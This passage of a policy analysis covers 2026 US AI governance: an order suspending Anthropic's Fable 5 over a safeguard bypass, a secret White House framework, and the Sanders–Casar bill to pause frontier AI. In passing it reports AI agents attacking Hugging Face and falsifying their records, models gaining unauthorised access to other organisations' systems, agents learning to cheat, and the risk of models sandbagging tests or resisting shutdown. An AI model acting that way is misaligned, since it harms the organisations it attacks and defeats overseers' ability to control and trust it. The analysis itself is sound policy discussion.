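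Cyber defenders objected to losing access to the models. AI Village, a group that organises public tests of AI safeguards at hacking conferences, argued in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that attackers now exploit newly reported software flaws so quickly that many volunteer developers need AI to keep up. Many of those developers are not American, and the order left the American ones without the models too. On 14 June, AI Village helped write an open letter asking the government to reconsider.

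It gave no figures for the damage, and nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unrepaired because of the suspension. Defenders could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. If weaker models could match the work in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, defenders could have used them for that part of their job. The loss was probably greater on harder problems, where Fable 5 was better than the alternatives.

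Two problems lasted beyond 30 June. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those to an older model. Companies may also have become more reluctant to share evidence. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, and the government responded with an order that took Anthropic's two newest models offline. A researcher who finds a similar flaw may now hesitate to tell officials.

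### A severity scale and an unpublished framework

In response to the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The June version has four criteria.

| Criterion | A bypass scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it gives users abilities well beyond those of existing tools, including weaker models |
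| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | it takes little skill or effort to turn into a real attack |
| Discoverability | other people can easily find or obtain it |

The first criterion measures marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence the bypass in Amazon's report would score very low on it. An agreed scale might have given officials something to check on the afternoon of 12 June. But the June proposal did not say how to combine the four scores, or what total should lead a developer to withdraw a model. Anthropic promised to respond immediately to the most severe bypasses, but the company would still judge the severity of a flaw in its own product.

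The government's framework under the June executive order had a wider purpose. A White House official said it was complete by its early August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it publicly (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies that attended a meeting about the final version could not scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely largely on memory.

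Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several sources said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, although nobody can withdraw them after release. Axios later reported that the final version had no process for telling the public about incidents, even though the White House presented it only weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) cites critics who fear that a private rulebook gives participating companies an advantage over smaller ones.

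In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some details are reasonable to keep secret, since a full description of a hacking test could help developers train their models to pass it, but that does not explain why companies and the public cannot know which models the framework covers.

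On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House does not seem to have released it since. In early November Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, promised that within "the next week or two" the government would list the existing laws that apply to AI companies (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). That list would not include the framework's threshold. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September also does not settle when the government may block a model.

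### Fast discretion or published thresholds?

Michael is also vice-chair of the task force that Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. That month he vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. According to SBS's Korean summary of the interview, *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, he cited the June order as an example and said people can trust the president to act urgently if a real problem arises.

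There is a good argument for such a power. A working bypass can spread online within hours, while a new regulation takes months. Officials may have intelligence they cannot publish, and a threshold written in advance may miss a danger nobody expected. The June order was also easy to reverse, unlike the American warning label on saccharin, which lasted 23 years. Even some critics of the order want the government to keep an emergency power. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi denies that there was any real bypass, but still thinks the White House must be able to demand a takedown for a good reason and deserves some deference in an emergency. Amodei had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks, after an outside assessment and with protection against arbitrary decisions.

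The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government can now remove a model without publishing its reasons or meeting any set standard. A president could use that power against a company for political reasons, or because he dislikes its model's outputs. Companies also cannot easily challenge a decision in court if they do not know the grounds for it. Michael's emphasis on cooperation makes this concern more serious, because a company's cooperation does not show whether its model is safe.

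Published thresholds would also help people learn from mistakes. If the government had stated in advance what a bypass must achieve before it would act, testers could have checked whether Amazon's bypass met that standard. Without such a standard, officials can describe almost any outcome as a success. They can say a shutdown worked if nothing bad happens afterward, or credit the new safeguards if nothing bad happens once the model returns.

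A longer shutdown should require stronger evidence. Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. A two-day shutdown costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. An 18-day shutdown costs $900 million and needs more than a 9% chance. These figures are invented, but they show why officials might reasonably start a shutdown after an alarming phone call and still need much better evidence to continue it the following week.

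Congress could pass a law letting officials suspend a model for a few days on suspicion alone, but requiring a test result and published reasons for any extension. During the pandemic, Britain's Parliament similarly let ministers act first but required regular votes for them to keep their temporary powers. In the Fable 5 case, a few days would probably have been enough to make the central comparison. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could match the results in Amazon's report, and government testers could have checked that claim over the weekend.

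## The 2026 bills to pause frontier AI development

The June order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause work on advanced AI at every leading developer in the United States. The pause would have no fixed end date and would last until a new government department was ready to regulate advanced AI. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, a still theoretical kind of AI that would outperform people at most intellectual tasks.

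### What the bills would stop

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act requires extra tests and paperwork. Under the House bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, or deploy one that was not already public.

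| Restriction | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training, changing or newly releasing systems above the threshold | The department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules |
| Approval | Advanced systems after the pause: developers submit plans before development and need approval before release | A new law |
| Ban | Superintelligence, and systems with certain warning signs of it | A new law |

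Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of the warning signs that the bill calls "precursor characteristics". They include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Some existing systems may already qualify, since agents involved in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their actions. Almost any chatbot can also bluff in a card game, so which systems qualify would depend heavily on how officials interpreted "deceive".

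The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released with the first announcement on 3 September, used the words "match or exceed", which would have outlawed a system that was only as capable as people. Officials could choose benchmarks to compare AI with people, but they could not safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so they would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking or evading shutdown.

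The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Some company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Other people could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years.

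Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. This may be the hardest part of the Act to undo, because even if Congress repealed the law, it could not easily restore a dissolved company.

Both bills remain in committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the proposal as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The sponsors want the Act to be a top priority if Democrats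 regain control of Congress. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### What the sponsors fear

Sanders and Casar's risk model is close to the loss-of-control model discussed earlier. In their model, developers lose control of increasingly capable systems, and AI takes over building its successors. The result is a system that can kill vast numbers of people, by itself or when directed by someone malicious. The sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives no probability for any of these steps.

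It does point to real events. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, MeriTalk describes three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test. Like the Hugging Face attack, these incidents support only the early steps of the risk model, because they involved poorly isolated tests of models well short of superintelligence.

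The sponsors also warn that AI can create viruses never seen before. In 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used an AI model called Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The pause would not have covered Evo, a specialised genetics model, because its training took far fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. These employees know the technology well, but nobody has validated their forecasts of its long-term effects either.

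### Acting before the evidence is complete

One good argument for the bill does not depend on those forecasts. If people lost control of a system that could outthink them and resist shutdown, they might never regain it. Only the catastrophe itself could confirm the last steps of the risk model, so a government that waits for every step to be confirmed will act too late. If it pauses development and the fear proves unfounded, it can let development resume.

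This is a strong reason not to demand proof, but it does not show that the danger is likely, so it still needs support from evidence about the early steps. It also assumes that the government can end the pause easily.

### Rival countries

As the earlier worked example showed, a domestic restriction is much harder to justify if foreign developers keep working. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement.

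The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty worked partly because inspectors could visit missile sites and count what each side had destroyed. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its power use, but it is harder to tell whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

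Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, telling Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September he had called for a verifiable deal between Trump and President Xi Jinping.

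The longer a pause lasts, the more it depends on what China does. If Chinese developers are a year behind, they would still be catching up with existing models during a six-month American pause, but by the end of a five-year pause they could have been ahead for four years. Chinese progress might also slow, because companies there learn from American models, but the United States could not count on that.

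### The cost of waiting

Casar says the bill would not stop all AI, and he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. Many scientific tools would be exempt. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of the bill's computing threshold. The main loss would be improvements to general-purpose models, including those that help scientists with research.

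The researcher Matthew Barnett emphasises this kind of loss in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay for an online debate on whether to halt AI development. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI would eventually prevent half of the world's 60 million or so annual deaths, each year of delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year pause would need a reduction of almost 4 points.

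The assumption that AI would prevent half of all deaths is invented and very generous. Even under that assumption, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 12% could accept a ten-year pause if it removed about a third of the risk. A quarter of the experts in the earlier forecasting tournament put the risk at 12% or higher. Someone who agreed with the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would barely accept a one-year pause, even if it removed the whole risk. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, both could accept a much longer pause. People who disagree about pausing may therefore disagree as much about how many deaths AI would prevent as about the risk of extinction.

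### Who could end the pause?

The condition for ending the pause concerns the department, so no test result would lift it, however reassuring about the danger. In March 2026, Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill with a similar condition, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI.

The president would nominate the department's secretary, the Senate would confirm the nominee, and Congress would provide the money. Any of them could prolong the pause by doing nothing. Something similar happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010. The Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013 because Republican senators who wanted to weaken the agency refused to approve one. Their refusal limited what the agency could do to companies, whereas a vacancy at the AI department would keep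 companies from training new models. People who wanted to stop AI permanently would therefore have a reason to prolong the vacancy.

A president who disliked the pause could do the opposite by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules. Trump would have an obvious reason to do so. The phrase "fully staffed" also invites lawsuits, because large government departments nearly always have vacancies.

If the department has a 50% chance each year of meeting the conditions, the pause would last two years on average, with a 3% chance of lasting more than five. If the chance is 10% a year, the pause would last ten years on average, with a 59% chance of lasting more than five, even if the evidence about AI were the same.

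Repealing the pause would normally require 60 votes in the Senate, plus either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. A sunset clause would prevent a forgotten pause from continuing indefinitely, but a deadlocked Congress could then let the pause lapse by accident, perhaps just as the evidence of danger was getting stronger.

Barnett worries that a temporary pause could become indefinite. As chips become cheaper and training methods improve, more people can build a forbidden model, so enforcing the pause would require increasingly intrusive surveillance, eventually worldwide. But the same difficulty makes a permanent worldwide pause less likely, because companies and countries would have growing reasons to break it. It seems more plausible that one country would keep its own pause long after others had moved ahead, losing the benefits of AI while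 remaining exposed to the risks.

### Would it cover ordinary models?

As in Europe, the threshold would cover some fairly ordinary models. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for the model behind R1 at about $5.6 million. That run used about a third of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so reaching the threshold at the same efficiency would cost about $17 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Many companies that are not at the frontier could afford that.

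The secretary would adjust the threshold every year, but either lowering or raising it would cause problems. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, as in the earlier example, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep the pause equally strict. The pause would then cover models the size of DeepSeek's. Raising the threshold would let companies resume work on older or weaker kinds of model, but the pause would no longer cover some new models as capable as those it was meant to stop.

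The rule against modifying covered models would also prevent a company from retraining its main model to remove a fault, unless the final rules made an exception. The company could probably still train a separate classifier to block dangerous requests, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, if the classifier stayed below the threshold.

### What researchers could learn during a pause

Nora Belrose, who studied the internal workings of AI models at the research group EleutherAI, took part in the same debate as Barnett. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she argues that safety researchers make progress by testing their ideas on capable models. On this view, a pause would take away the feedback they need, so the years gained would be much less useful than they seem.

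Whether she is right depends on the question that researchers want to answer.

| Question | Could they study it during the pause? |
|---|---|
| Do today's models help beginners do laboratory work? | Yes, and the models would not go out of date during the trial |
| Can today's models break into networks with live defenders? | Yes |
| Did particular training runs teach OpenAI's agents to cheat? | Partly: investigators could study old records but not retrain the model to check |
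| Does a new training method make a frontier model more honest? | Only on models below the threshold |
| Would a much more capable model escape human control? | Hardly: nobody could build one, though smaller models might offer clues |

Belrose's argument is therefore strong for research that requires training but weak for research that studies finished models. A pause would let slow studies such as the biology trial catch up with the newest models, and would give governments time to build secure testing facilities. But even during a pause, someone has to pay for these studies, and developers have to give researchers access.

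Congress could reduce the problem by allowing safety experiments on covered models in secure facilities. Officials would then have to decide which experiments count as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary work as safety research.

Belrose also warns of a sudden jump after a pause, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and developers could do much more with them once it ended. Suppose the largest training run that a company can afford doubles every year. After a three-year pause, the next model could use eight times as much compute as the last, without the smaller steps at which people might have noticed a problem. This is a serious objection to a pause that simply expires, but it applies less to Sanders and Casar's version, because developers would still need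 to submit plans afterwards and the department could make them scale up gradually. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models, which would make the jump smaller.

Third, she worries that researchers would move to countries with looser rules. Export controls on chips might discourage that, but they would not stop people or ideas from leaving.

### Restrictions that depend on a test

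Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, describes a more conditional approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to keep ordinary users from getting that help.

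Under this approach, a test of the model's abilities triggers the restriction, and adequate safeguards end it. As with the blueprint that Li's group proposed in 2024, people can agree to it without agreeing on when the ability will arrive. But a commitment also requires a test that works before the harm occurs and safeguards known to be adequate. Both are more plausible for biological weapons than for a system that might deliberately do badly on the test.

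In a letter to AI companies, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted pledges by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to pause or stop development if their safeguards fell behind their models, and accused them of betraying those pledges. Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge in February 2026. Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In 2025 OpenAI pledged to "halt further development" of models that reached its "critical" level until strong safeguards were in place. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. It had paused some training in August, and it began releasing the model on 3 September, with the most powerful hacking abilities reserved for a small group. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the assessment and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient,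 though it may have applied the pledge reasonably.

Members of Congress have proposed two less drastic measures that would give more of these decisions to the government. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off. The secretary of homeland security could order either step for a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

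A working off switch and a national testing programme are low-regret measures, meaning they are worth adopting even if the risk of catastrophe proves small. They would also make a later pause easier to justify and enforce. Neither would help much if the first dangerous system appeared before officials knew what to test for, or if that system could stop people from using the switch.

### Pacing development by agreement

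In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down the industry. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies would coordinate how quickly they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

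Evaluators inside a company could see models before release, when a warning is most useful. Coordinating the pace of development is harder, because competitors who agree to limit their output may break competition law, and each company gains by going slightly faster than the others. Amodei's company is one of the leaders, so it would also benefit from an agreement that made it harder for others to catch up. Slower progress could still be a good idea, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone independent set the terms.

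On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. Casar had already criticised voluntary commitments, saying that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

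| Proposal | What would trigger a restriction | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Congress passes the Act | The department is fully staffed and has issued its rules |
| Karnofsky's if-then commitments | A test finds a specified dangerous ability | Adequate safeguards are in place |
| Amodei's proposal | Companies or governments agree to slow down | They agree to speed up again |
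| White House accord | A company acts on its own controls or an auditor's warning | The company decides |

Only Karnofsky's approach directly links both the start and the end of a restriction to evidence about the model. Its main weakness is that a dangerous model could pass the tests, which is the case that worries Sanders and Casar most. Congress could address this by requiring developers to stop at a set level of ability until independent evaluators have a test they trust. Supporters of a pause would get a halt before a catastrophe rather than after it, and developers would know what research could end the halt. But if nobody created such a test, the restriction could last as long as the pause that Barnett fears.
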